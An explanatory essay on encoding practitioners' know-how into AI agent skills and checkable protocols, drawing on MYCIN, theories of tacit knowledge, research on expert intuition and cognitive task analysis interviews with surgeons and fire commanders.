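# Encoding expert practitioners' know-how into AI agent skills and checkable protocols

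## What agent skills are and what they are meant to carry

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions that an AI agent opens when a task requires it. Organisations write skills to pass on their people's working knowledge, such as the order in which a team does a job and the mistakes it has learned to look for. The present format dates from October 2025, but researchers were already turning physicians' rules of thumb into computer programs in the 1970s.

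Suppose a manager asks an agent for a summary of the company's current product strategy. The agent can search the shared drive, open what it finds and write a fluent page. But it lacks the company's conventions: the company marks finished documents with `_FINAL`, keeps its quarterly plans in their own folder, and prefers papers from the last six months for questions about current strategy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and devised the skill format, gives a sample skill for almost this situation in *Skills explained* (2025). The sample, written for an invented firm called Meridian Tech, is about a page long. It lists the folders, explains the file names and sets out a five-step search.

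Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) compares today's agents to a mathematical genius who works out tax returns from first principles, and argues that most people would choose an experienced tax professional instead. The comparison slightly overstates what skills can carry, because only some of what the professional has learned from thousands of returns consists of steps and conventions that are easy to write down, and the rest may be impossible to put in writing.

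*Explicit knowledge* is know-how that its holder has stated, such as the meaning of `_FINAL` in the Meridian skill. *Tacit knowledge* is know-how that its holder uses but has not stated, or cannot fully state. For example, a long-serving employee might distrust certain "final" plans because of who wrote them, but never think to mention it. A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb that links a cue to a judgment or an action, such as the preference for recent papers. A *protocol* is an ordered procedure in which each step has a stated condition for counting as done. A *check* is a test, run by code, a model or a person, of whether the agent has done a step or whether the result is acceptable.

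By this definition, the Meridian skill is not yet a protocol. The agent must first retrieve three to five documents, which anyone can count. It must then cross-reference them with the planning folder "for context", but the skill includes no way to tell when the agent has done enough.

### Agents, models and harnesses

The *model* here is a large language model, a trained network that takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file by itself. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. An *agent* is a model working through a task in this way over many steps. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle as observation, reasoning, action and then a new observation.

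A model can use only what it learned in training and the text in its *context window*, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Training is unlikely to have covered one company's filing habits, so these have to be added to the context window when they are relevant, and a skill is a way to do that.

### The format and its three loading stages

The format has few requirements. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the standard's reference document, defines a skill as a directory containing at least one file, called SKILL.md. The file opens with a short header with two required fields. The *name* has at most 64 characters (lower-case letters, digits and hyphens) and must match the folder's name. The *description* has at most 1,024 characters and should cover both what the skill does and when to use it. The specification gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description. Its good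 example lists the operations, such as extracting tables and filling in forms, and the words in a user's request that should trigger the skill.

The instructions follow the header, in ordinary prose with no restrictions on their form. The specification recommends including step-by-step instructions, examples of inputs and outputs, and common edge cases. Optional folders can sit beside the file: `scripts` for code the agent can run, `references` for documents it can consult, and `assets` for templates and data.

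Agents load this material in stages, which Agent Skills, the project that maintains the standard, calls discovery, activation and execution:

1. **Discovery.** At start-up the agent sees only the name and description of each installed skill, at a cost of about 100 tokens apiece. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)
2. **Activation.** When a task seems to match a description, the agent reads the whole of SKILL.md. The specification recommends keeping the instructions under 5,000 tokens and the file under 500 lines.
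3. **Execution.** The agent follows the instructions, and opens the other files or runs the scripts only as it needs them.

Skills are designed this way to save tokens. A library of 200 skills takes up about 20,000 tokens at start-up, whereas 200 instruction files of the maximum recommended length would take up a million.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes how Claude uses a skill to fill in a PDF form. At first, the context window holds Claude's general instructions, the user's message and a short entry for each installed skill. Claude chooses the PDF skill and reads its SKILL.md, which points to two more files, then opens the one about forms. It can also run a bundled Python script that extracts the form's fields, without reading the script or the PDF into the context window. Anthropic's reasons for bundling code are that it does the same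 thing every time and that some operations, such as sorting a list, take far more computation when a model works through them token by token.

The model normally decides whether to open a skill and how closely to follow it afterwards. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can also open a skill themselves by typing its name. The skill format does not determine how closely the agent follows the skill.

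A skill with wrong instructions can still pass the standard's validation tool, which checks only the header and the naming rules. Zhou and colleagues define a skill as a triple, $S = (M, R, C)$, where $M$ is the main instruction document, $R$ the set of supporting resources and $C$ the conditions under which an agent should retrieve and apply the skill. In a SKILL.md file, the description states these conditions. Zhou and colleagues also expect a skill to convey which heuristics and failure modes matter and how to judge completion, but the specification requires neither.

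### How a skill differs from a prompt, a document, a tool and training

A *prompt* is what a user types for a particular task, and it lasts only as long as the conversation. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, part of the Claude Code manual, recommends creating a skill when someone keeps pasting the same checklist or procedure into the chat. Once a skill is loaded, its text sits in the context window beside the prompt, and the model reads both in the same way. Unlike a prompt, a skill is stored in a fixed place, can have a version history, and has a description that lets the agent find it without the user asking for it.

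A *retrieved document* mostly supplies facts. The harness searches a store of files and adds the passages relevant to the question. Meridian's market reports would belong in such a store, and the method for searching them belongs in a skill. The distinction is not sharp, since a skill can include its own reference documents.

*Tools* let an agent act on outside systems such as a database or a mail server. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for such connections. In Anthropic's example of a database, MCP handles the connection, while the instruction to always filter by date range first belongs in a skill. Zhou and colleagues describe a "procedural gap" between having tools and knowing how to use them. An agent with a dozen tools still has to work out when to use each one, in what order, what to do when one fails and how to validate the results.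 Without a skill, it has to work this out again for every task.

*Further training* changes the model's parameters. Knowledge added this way is always present, but Zhou and colleagues describe it as static and opaque, and often weak in specialised or fast-changing fields. A skill does not change the parameters. The people who own the procedure can read it, correct it at any time and later use it with another company's model. However, the agent has the knowledge only while the skill is loaded.

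### From one company's feature to a shared standard

Anthropic introduced skills on 16 October 2025 and compared writing one to putting together an onboarding guide for a new hire. On 18 December it made the specification an open standard so that anyone could share and deploy skills more easily, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic makes agent Skills an open standard* (2025). On 22 October 2026 the format moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a neutral host for open projects to which several AI companies contribute. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced it with three other new projects. A steering committee with maintainers from several organisations now guides the standard.

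According to the foundation's figures on the day of the move, reported in Angie Jones's *Agent Skills* (2026), more than 70 agent platforms supported the format, and skills.sh, a public registry, had gained over a million skills in seven months. Users had installed them nearly 280 million times. Zhou and colleagues, whose survey covers research up to April 2026, put skills.sh at just over 90,000 skills and a competing registry, SkillsMP, at more than 700,000.

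These numbers are counts of publications and downloads. They don't show how many of the million skills contain anything a practitioner would recognise as know-how, or whether using the skills improves agents' work.

The contents of skills vary. Anthropic describes a status-report writer of about 100 lines, mostly templates and formatting, and an RNA sequencing pipeline of more than 2,500 lines that coordinates several analysis programs. Its health-care skills include one for prior authorisation, the review in which an insurer decides whether to cover a treatment. The agent cross-references coverage requirements, clinical guidelines and the patient's records. Much of the material inside companies is more specific to the company. According to Jones, engineers at the payments company Block share hundreds of internal skills for jobs such as incident response and code review, and use them with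 agents from several suppliers.

### Expert systems and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Fifty years earlier, developers encoded practitioners' knowledge in *expert systems*, programs that reach decisions in a specialised field by applying if-then rules. They kept the rules in a knowledge base, separate from the inference engine that applied them, so they could add a rule without rewriting the program. One of the best-known examples is MYCIN, which a team at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics for serious infections, often before the laboratory had identified the organism.

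*Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of the book MYCIN's builders wrote about the project, shows how a user entered one rule. Paraphrased, the rule is that if an organism is a gram-negative rod, is anaerobic, came from the patient's blood and probably entered through the gut, it is probably a *Bacteroides*. The user typed the conditions in stylised English and rated the conclusion 9 on a scale of 1 to 10. The program then printed its interpretation of the rule for the user to approve, with the strength recorded as 0.9.

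That number is a *certainty factor*, which could run from −1 to +1. For evidence $e$ in favour of a conclusion $h$, the builders offer this as an approximation:

$$CF \approx \frac{P(h \mid e) - P(h)}{1 - P(h)}$$

Here $P(h)$ is the probability of the conclusion before the evidence and $P(h \mid e)$ is the probability after it. If a physician considered an organism 20% likely beforehand and 60% likely afterwards, the factor would be 0.4 divided by 0.8, or 0.5. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the same book, the team concedes that in practice the experts' numbers also reflected the danger of leaving an organism untreated, and that four or five grades of strength would have been enough.

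During a consultation, MYCIN worked mainly backwards from a possible conclusion. It looked up the rules that could support that conclusion and prompted the physician for the facts those rules required.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a postdoctoral fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists then graded all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

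| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (80 per prescriber) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 |
| Faculty specialists (mean of five) | 55.5% | 4.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 |

This was a strong result for a set of written rules, though a narrow one. The best of the five faculty specialists scored 62.5%, two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN. The significance test rejected the hypothesis that evaluators had rated all ten prescribers equally, but it did not show that MYCIN was better than the best specialist. Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as the main limitation. The result is also limited because everyone worked from a summary, after somebody else had examined the patient and decided what was worth recording. The team had originally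 intended to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and it retired the infectious-disease knowledge base in 1978.

Getting the rules from experts was the slow part. The Stanford researchers had already met this difficulty in DENDRAL, their earlier chemistry program, and it became known as the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*. *Knowledge Engineering* defines knowledge acquisition as the "transfer and transformation of problem-solving expertise" from a source, usually a human expert, to a program. An intermediary called a knowledge engineer did most of the transferring. The expert described a rule, and the engineer encoded it and reran old cases to see what it had broken. They discussed the failures and the expert tried new cases, then they repeated the process.

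Keeping the rules separate from the program simplified this work, "but not to the extent we had hoped". The team had assumed that an expert could write a new rule without looking at the others. In practice, some experts needed to see similar rules before they could decide how strong the new one should be, and sometimes they had to understand how the program would use it.

Skills remove part of this labour, because a model reads ordinary prose and nobody has to translate an expert's sentences into a formal language. Anthropic reports that product managers and analysts now write skills themselves. But MYCIN's builders thought the hardest part came before any translation, when they had to help the expert conceptualise and structure the subject, and an empty SKILL.md file does not help with that.

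Prose instructions are also harder to check for contradictions than the old rules were, and less certain to be applied. EMYCIN, the general-purpose system that the team derived from MYCIN, could compare a new rule with the existing ones and report a direct contradiction, because all of them used the same formal terms. MYCIN also tried every rule relevant to the question it was working on. A skill can pass the standard's validator even if two of its paragraphs contradict each other, and an agent can read a good instruction and fail to follow it.

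## Deciding which heuristics can be written down

MYCIN's physicians put some of their know-how into rules, slowly and with a lot of help. People who study expertise disagree about how much more such experts could state, given enough time. Some think that part of any expert's know-how can never be written down. Others think most of it stays unwritten because writing it down takes more effort than it's worth. A team writing a skill needs to know which view is right, because making know-how easier to write down helps only where effort is the obstacle.

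### Four accounts of the limit

Michael Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) explains why. A cyclist attends to the road and relies on many small movements to stay upright. Polanyi calls awareness of the road *focal* and awareness of the movements *subsidiary*. People can usually describe what they attend to, but often not what they rely on. Turning their attention to what they rely on spoils the performance, as when a batter looks at the bat instead of the ball and misses the stroke. Polanyi found the same pattern in recognition. A medical student can memorise the symptoms of a disease and still be unable to use the list before practising at the bedside.

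Polanyi thought more of a skill could be written down than the slogan suggests. He accepted that motion studies can identify some of its movements. He also cited an experiment in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to anticipate the shocks, but when asked which syllables preceded them, they named the wrong ones. Once someone had identified the cues in experiments of this kind, people could observe them readily. So an outsider can sometimes name a cue that an expert uses but cannot name. However, Polanyi thought no instruction could supply the last step, in which learners discover for themselves how to put the pieces together.

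*A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980) describes learners who begin with explicit rules and end by responding to whole situations. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004) illustrates a revised version with a driver. The *novice* shifts into second gear when the speedometer reaches 10, a rule that stalls the car on a hill. The *advanced beginner* shifts up when the engine sounds as if it is racing, a cue that no list of features captures. The *competent* driver copes with the growing number of cues by choosing a plan, such as watching the car's speed on a bend, and ignoring cues that don't matter to it. The *proficient* driver feels at once that the car is going too fast but still has to decide what to do, while the *expert* brakes without having to decide.

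The Dreyfus brothers drew mainly on performers' own reports, including interviews with pilots. They also had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. He can hardly have been calculating his moves consciously, but the experiment could not show what his brain was doing instead. In 1980 the brothers conceded that stored abstract rules could not be ruled out in principle, but insisted that no experiment supported them.

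Experts also seem to deliberate more than this model allows. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe research on fire commanders, who usually think of just one course of action. They then run through it in their minds, and change it if they foresee a problem. (Daniel Kahneman had spent his career on the errors of intuitive judgment and Gary Klein on its successes. They wrote the paper to find out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly didn't.)

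The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds by the reason it is tacit, a scheme he set out in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* and returned to in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, his reply to two reviews of the book. *Relational* tacit knowledge is tacit for no deep reason, for example because someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear. Collins's first study was of scientists building a new kind of laser, and much of what they had to learn from one another was relational. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community and includes its sense of what is acceptable.

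Collins thinks that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that no one can now foresee a way to do so with collective knowledge. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, for example, but judging how much variation in a finished loaf is acceptable depends on the community's standards. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) objects that Collins's evidence concerns only dealings between people and does not establish that a group as such knows anything. The dispute makes little difference to someone writing a skill, because on either view newcomers would learn the standard from people who already apply it.

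Economists have been more sceptical. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) criticise their colleagues' loose use of the word "tacit". Their central idea is the *codebook*, an authorised dictionary that a group uses to interpret its documents. Kimble (2013) explains in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* that a codebook may exist even though nobody seems to use one. Researchers in a well-documented field may know theirs so well that they never open it, leading a visitor to conclude that they work by instinct. Other groups have no codebook, often because everyone agrees on how to do the work and has never needed one. Cowan and colleagues accept that some knowledge is impossible to articulate, but set it aside as "not very interesting". They argue that whether to write down the rest depends on the perceived costs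 and benefits.

### Where the accounts conflict

Collins's relational knowledge is nearly the same as what the economists Cowan and colleagues describe as knowledge that is unwritten but could be written down. Collins considers a community's standards, which fall outside this category, central to the subject, whereas Cowan and colleagues leave whatever can't be articulated out of their analysis.

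Polanyi's view conflicts with a more basic assumption made by the economists Cowan and colleagues, that someone can sort knowledge into a part to write down and a part to leave unwritten. For Polanyi, every statement depends on a reader's unstated understanding, so writing can never make knowledge wholly explicit. Kimble mostly agrees with Polanyi and warns that an organisation that writes down part of its know-how may forget the rest. Xerox's early knowledge management projects recorded how the company thought people should do the work, but left out the informal practice that later turned out to be vital.

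It is easy to draw too much from the claim that experts stop following rules. Even if an expert follows no rule, a written rule may match the expert's results. MYCIN's did, on written summaries of cases. Kahneman and Klein describe a more striking result, which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg published in 1970. Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's own answers:

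$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_{11}x_{11}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_{11}$ are the patient's scores on the test's eleven scales, and the weights $b$ are chosen to best reproduce that clinician's judgments. On a new set of cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were modeled on. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to human inconsistency. A clinician can judge the same profile differently on another day, whereas the formula always gives it the same result.

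So even if Dreyfus and Dreyfus are right about how experts think, that may not tell us much about what a written procedure can do. But Goldberg's result is also limited, because all eleven cues were already numbers on a page and nobody had to notice them first.

### The regress of rules

Philosophers usually trace a more general argument against complete written procedures to Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein. To apply a rule, a reader has to recognise that it covers the case at hand. If that takes another rule, the reader has to know how to apply that one as well.

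The sample skill for Meridian Tech told the agent to prefer papers from the last six months for questions about current strategy. The author could define these as questions about plans for this financial year. But if someone then asks whether the company is still serious about Asia, the author has to explain what counts as a question about plans. The explanations either go on forever, return to words the author has already used, or stop at something the reader can do without a rule. Kimble reports Paul Duguid's version of this argument against the economists, that a codebook needs another codebook to explain it unless it somehow explains itself. Polanyi made a similar point about *maxims*, the general advice that practitioners give one another, arguing that applying them well is itself an art.

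The argument shows that no text is complete for every possible reader. A text may still be enough for a particular reader, since the explanations can stop wherever that reader already knows what to do. Cowan and colleagues accept a similar view, that a document perfectly clear to one person may leave much tacit for a second and be incomprehensible to a third. How much an author has to write therefore depends on who or what will read it.

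### What changes when the reader is a language model

An expert system had almost no background knowledge of its own. MYCIN's builders had to add every term in a rule to the program's vocabulary. The program also relied on people for the final step of recognizing, for example, that the organism under the microscope was a gram-negative rod, and typing that in.

A language model's training text includes many uses of words such as "routine", "unusual" and "overextended", so a skill writer can often leave them undefined. Dreyfus distinguishes a novice's rule, which refers to features that anyone can recognise, from a maxim such as "attack a weakened king's side", which is useful only to someone who already has some understanding of the game. MYCIN's builders had to write rules, but a skill writer can also use maxims, at least in fields that public writing covers well, and expect the model to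 recognise an ordinary case.

Background knowledge doesn't help with cues that never reach the agent, such as the sound of an engine or a client's hesitation on the phone. It also helps little with standards that one group holds but has never published. A model can roughly identify what lawyers generally call a material change to a contract, but it can't apply one firm's rule that any change to the payment dates is material unless somebody writes that rule down.

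Omissions of this kind are harder to notice in a skill written for a language model than in an expert system. MYCIN could not use a term its builders had not defined, so someone entering a rule would probably notice the gap. A language model can supply a plausible meaning and continue.

Language models already handle much of what Collins would call collective knowledge, such as the right tone for a letter of condolence. This is consistent with his view, because the models learned these conventions from text people wrote for other purposes, rather than from someone writing the conventions down for them. It does mean that a machine may be able to do something nobody can state as a rule, so examples may work when instructions don't.

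Cowan and Foray (1997), in *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge*, divide codification into building a model of the subject, creating a language for it and writing the messages. They observed that new technology was generally making codification cheaper. An AI agent that understands ordinary prose removes most of the cost of creating a language, but not the cost of working out which distinctions matter. Kimble points out that maintenance also costs money, because each new entry draws on the old ones and may disturb them, especially where people have not yet settled their terms.

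On balance, it now makes sense to write down many more heuristics than it did in 1980. These include rare or local ones that would never have justified a knowledge engineer's time.

### When expert intuition deserves copying

Some heuristics are easy to write down but not worth having. Kahneman and Klein argue that skilled intuition develops only under two conditions. The environment must be regular, with stable relationships between identifiable cues and what happens next. People must also have the opportunity to learn those relationships through long practice and quick, unambiguous feedback.

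A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, and a commander who has attended many fires has had the chance to learn it. Years of trading shares offer little to learn from, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that could predict it. Long-range political forecasting also fails the first condition. In Philip Tetlock's research, highly educated specialists did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

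Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues to confirm it without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions kept coming true because he was infecting them.

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers had looked mainly at fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while cognitive researchers had looked at static ones, such as physics. Kahneman and Klein report that Shanteau found real expertise in livestock judges, test pilots, grain inspectors and accountants, among others, but poor performance in experienced stockbrokers, court judges, college admissions officers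 and intelligence analysts.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, one of professions whose experts perform well and one of professions whose experts perform poorly. An auditor may be very good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and believe it is the rule in most professions. A team should therefore ask how skilled an expert is at each task, since even its most experienced auditor will have some habits worth copying and others that are not.

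An auditor's confidence does not help to tell reliable heuristics from unreliable ones. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. The training school's results showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he went on feeling sure.

Where cues are weak, a statistical formula often does better than the expert. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared the two. Formulas did better in 63 studies and clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Such formulas have largely taken over in lending, making decisions faster and fairer. If an organisation has enough records of similar cases and a reliable measure of the outcome, its agent should probably run a formula instead of imitating a loan officer, since a skill that copied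 the officer's hunches would only apply them more consistently.

### Four questions for sorting heuristics

These findings suggest a procedure with four possible outcomes for deciding what to do with a heuristic. A *fixed rule* links a plain fact to an action. A *rule with a judged condition* also prescribes an action, but the agent has to interpret the situation to decide whether it applies. *Examples only* means giving the agent sample cases with the experts' verdicts, because the experts cannot name what they are responding to. The last outcome is to leave the heuristic to a person.

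1. Can someone name the cue, and can the agent observe it? A plain fact in a file points to a fixed rule, and a cue that needs interpretation points to a judged condition. If experts recognise the cue without being able to name it, and the agent can see the same material, examples may work. If the agent cannot observe the cue, a person has to make the judgment or at least supply the observation.
2. Do experts agree? The way to find out is to give several of them the same cases separately. If they disagree about house practice, someone with authority can pick a convention. If they disagree about a fact or a prediction, the team needs feedback to settle it.
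3. Does feedback show who was right? Experts can agree and all be wrong. A convention such as a file-naming scheme is an exception, because there the agreement is what makes the answer right. A prediction without feedback should stay with a person, who should not put too much trust in it either.
4. Is checking cheaper than doing? Kahneman and Klein mention a puzzle that asks for one word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find "sky", but everyone can see that it is right. When work has this property, a team can afford to give the agent looser guidance and catch the mistakes. When checking means doing the whole job again, the agent saves little. The checks may also lapse, since people tend to become less vigilant once an automatic system is in charge.

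The questions draw on separate lines of research and are not a validated test. They apply to one heuristic at a time, because most jobs involve several kinds. The table applies them to nine heuristics. Some come from the studies and systems described above, and those about precedents, failing services and readable code are common professional practice. The entries are judgments about typical conditions, and a particular team might answer differently.

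| Heuristic | Cue named and observable? | Do experts agree? | Does feedback show who was right? | Is checking cheaper? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software: filter a database query by date range first | Yes | Yes, as a team convention | Yes, when the query runs | Yes | Fixed rule |
| Research: calculate a study's sample size instead of estimating it | Yes, once the researcher has stated the aims | Yes, on the method | Yes, by simulation | Yes | Fixed rule |
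| Medicine: suspect *Bacteroides* if an anaerobic, gram-negative rod from the blood probably entered through the gut | Mostly, but the point of entry needs judgment | Probably | Yes, from the laboratory | Yes, once the result arrives | Rule with a judged condition |
| Law: before citing a precedent, make sure no later court has overruled it | Later cases are easy to find, but their effect needs judgment | Yes | Usually, from opponents and courts | Yes | Rule with a judged condition |
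| Software: when a working service fails, look first at the latest relevant change | Changes are on record, but relevance needs judgment | Mostly | Yes, after undoing the change | Yes | Rule with a judged condition |
| Software: send back code that the next engineer would struggle to read | Visible but hard to name | Within a team | Slowly | Yes | Examples only |
| Research: identify an insect's species from its general look | Visible in good photographs but hard to name | Usually, among specialists | Yes, from reference specimens | Yes | Examples only |
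| Medicine: suspect an infection in a newborn before the blood test is positive | Not from records alone | Largely | Yes, from later tests | No, someone has to examine the infant | Left to a person |
| Law: set bail largely on the probation officer's recommendation | Yes | Unclear | Only in part | No | Left to a person |

For the sample size, the right course is to ignore the experts' intuition. In the first study that Kahneman and Amos Tversky published together, in 1971, experienced methodologists chose unsuitable sample sizes when they went by feel. Two of the participants had written statistics textbooks. A skill should carry the textbook's method instead. To compare the averages of two equal groups, the usual approximation for the number of people in each is

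$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measurements, $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and the two $z$ values come from a table of the normal distribution. They depend on $\alpha$, the accepted risk of a false alarm, and $\beta$, the accepted risk of missing a real difference. With risks of 5% and 20%, the $z$ values are about 1.96 and 0.84. If $\delta$ is half of $\sigma$, each group needs 63 people. An agent can do this arithmetic every time, but a researcher who knows the subject still has to choose $\delta$.

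An agent can read a bail recommendation, but it is hard to know which bail practice the agent should copy. Dreyfus and Dreyfus cite research in which judges followed published guidelines when they knew they were in an experiment, while in court the same judges relied heavily on recommendations from attorneys and probation officers. They concluded that experience had taught the judges to trust experts over rules.

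Court judges are on Shanteau's list of poor performers, and they get feedback on only some of their decisions. A judge can find out whether a released defendant came back to court but never learns what a detained one would have done. A skill based on what the judges said would contain the guidelines, while one based on their records would tell the agent to defer to the probation officer. Neither source shows whether following the guidelines or deferring to the officer is better.

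Whether code passes review depends heavily on the team, because engineers at one company may accept code that engineers at another would reject. Similarly, Collins's bakers need to know how much variation their customers accept. A general-purpose model has learned the public conventions, so the most useful examples are those where the team departs from them.

The heuristic about newborns could move to another row. In the study that Kahneman and Klein describe, experienced nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did, but at first they could not say how. When researchers asked them about specific incidents, the nurses described a range of cues. Some had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis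 of a training programme. If nurses entered these cues in the infant's chart, an agent could watch for them there, and the heuristic would become a rule with a judged condition. So when an expert says "I just know", the first question is still open, and asking about specific incidents may help answer it.

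## Interviewing practitioners about how they work

Once researchers asked about specific infants, the neonatal nurses could name the cues they used. A team building a skill may first try the simpler approach of asking its best practitioner to write the procedure down. Three studies of surgeons suggest how much the written procedure would leave out.

### What experts leave out

A cricothyrotomy is an emergency operation in which a surgeon opens the patient's airway through the front of the neck. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching it. They then interviewed the experts using *cognitive task analysis*, a set of structured interview and observation methods for identifying the cues and decisions behind skilled work. They interviewed three more surgeons the same way and drew up a "gold standard" list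 of 46 steps.

While teaching, the experts omitted an average of 71% of the clinical knowledge steps, 51% of the action steps and 73% of the decision steps, or about 28 of the 46 steps in all. They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time. They described more in the interviews, averaging 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% after prompting.

These figures are rough because there were only three experts and five decision steps. The list of steps also came from the same kind of interview that the study was testing. If all the surgeons performed a step without noticing it, the list would omit it too, and the experts would look more thorough than they were. Listing a step that some good surgeons skip would make the experts look less thorough than they were.

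Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, had found much the same with colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Three colorectal surgeons, all known as outstanding teachers, thought aloud while residents watched. The most thorough explained how to perform half of the 26 essential steps and mentioned 43% of the 16 decisions, which included judging how hard to push without causing harm. The other two explained 30% and 26% of the steps.

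Teachers often simplify for beginners, so the researchers told the surgeons to be as complete as possible and later let them add anything they had missed. But one analyst compiled both lists from interviews with the same three surgeons.

The third study, *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012), covered the femoral artery shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury in the thigh. Four of the ten trauma surgeons described the procedure from memory, five described it with instruments and visual aids in front of them, and one had a cognitive task analysis interview. The surgeons working from memory omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. The interview produced a description about 70% more complete and accurate than the others, but with one interviewee it is hard to separate the method's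 effect from the surgeon's. Using the instruments also helped surgeons remember the steps, which suggests letting practitioners do the work, or at least open the files, while they describe it.

Sullivan and colleagues think that experts omit steps because practice has made those steps automatic. The experts no longer attend to what they are doing, so they have little to report.

A written procedure might be more complete than a spoken lesson because its author can reread it. A language model can fill some gaps from its training, but rarely those that depend on one organisation's clients or equipment.

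### The critical decision method

In *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, Militello (2026) mentions a review that classified more than 100 cognitive task analysis methods. The best established is the *critical decision method*, which Gary Klein's company developed in the 1980s while studying fire commanders. Klein and others later used it with paramedics, tank platoon leaders and design engineers. Militello's early projects ranged from fighter pilots' tactics to how people remove laundry stains.

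*Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes a method for interviewing a practitioner about one past case in a single session of up to two hours.

The interviewer first helps the practitioner choose a hard case, one in which someone with less experience might have failed, because routine cases mostly show what any trained person would do. Cases involving mistakes are also useful. Klein and MacGregor preferred cases from the previous three months, but found that people still remembered dramatic ones clearly after a year or more.

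The practitioner then tells the story from beginning to end while the interviewer mostly listens. Early interruptions make the conversation feel like an interrogation, and the interviewer doesn't yet know which details matter.

Next, the interviewer and practitioner build a timeline together. AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide to the older method that Klein's company started from, recommends including physical events, such as an alarm going off, and what the person noticed and thought at the time. Going over the story again exposes gaps and contradictions and often brings back more details. Klein and MacGregor also let people draw a map of the scene. For office work, the equivalent might be the original emails and drafts.

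The interviewer uses the timeline to find the *decision points*, the moments when someone could reasonably have done something else. The practitioner may not remember deciding anything at these moments. The fire commanders often acted on the first option that came to mind, so asking only about the options they had compared would have missed many of their decisions. A decision point therefore includes any moment when a less experienced person might have acted differently.

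At each decision point, the interviewer asks what the practitioner noticed, what they expected to happen, what they were trying to achieve and what else they could have done. The table gives examples from Klein and MacGregor's account, and its last column shows where each kind of answer could go in a skill.

| Subject of the question | Example | Possible use in a skill |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | The colour of the smoke indicated how hot the fire was | The condition of a rule |
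| Causes | The construction of the roof determined whether firefighters could go onto it | The reason for a rule, to help the agent with cases the rule doesn't mention |
| Changes of goal | The fire is too advanced to put out, so the crew has to evacuate the residents | A point at which to abandon the procedure |
| Similar cases | A commander remembered a billboard falling when its supports burned, and had the crowd moved back | A worked example |
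| Missing information | Military officers wanted to know more exactly where the enemy was | Something to look up or ask for before acting |
| Errors | A cadet chose a poor position for a tank because of a failure to judge what others could see from theirs | A warning or a check |

Finally, the interviewer varies the facts. In the study of wildland firefighters, one of the most useful questions was what might have happened if the commander had not taken a particular action. The answers showed what the commander had expected and why the action seemed necessary. Changing one detail of the case at a time also helps someone writing a skill. If changing a detail would have changed the decision, that detail probably belongs in the rule.

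### From a vague answer to a rule

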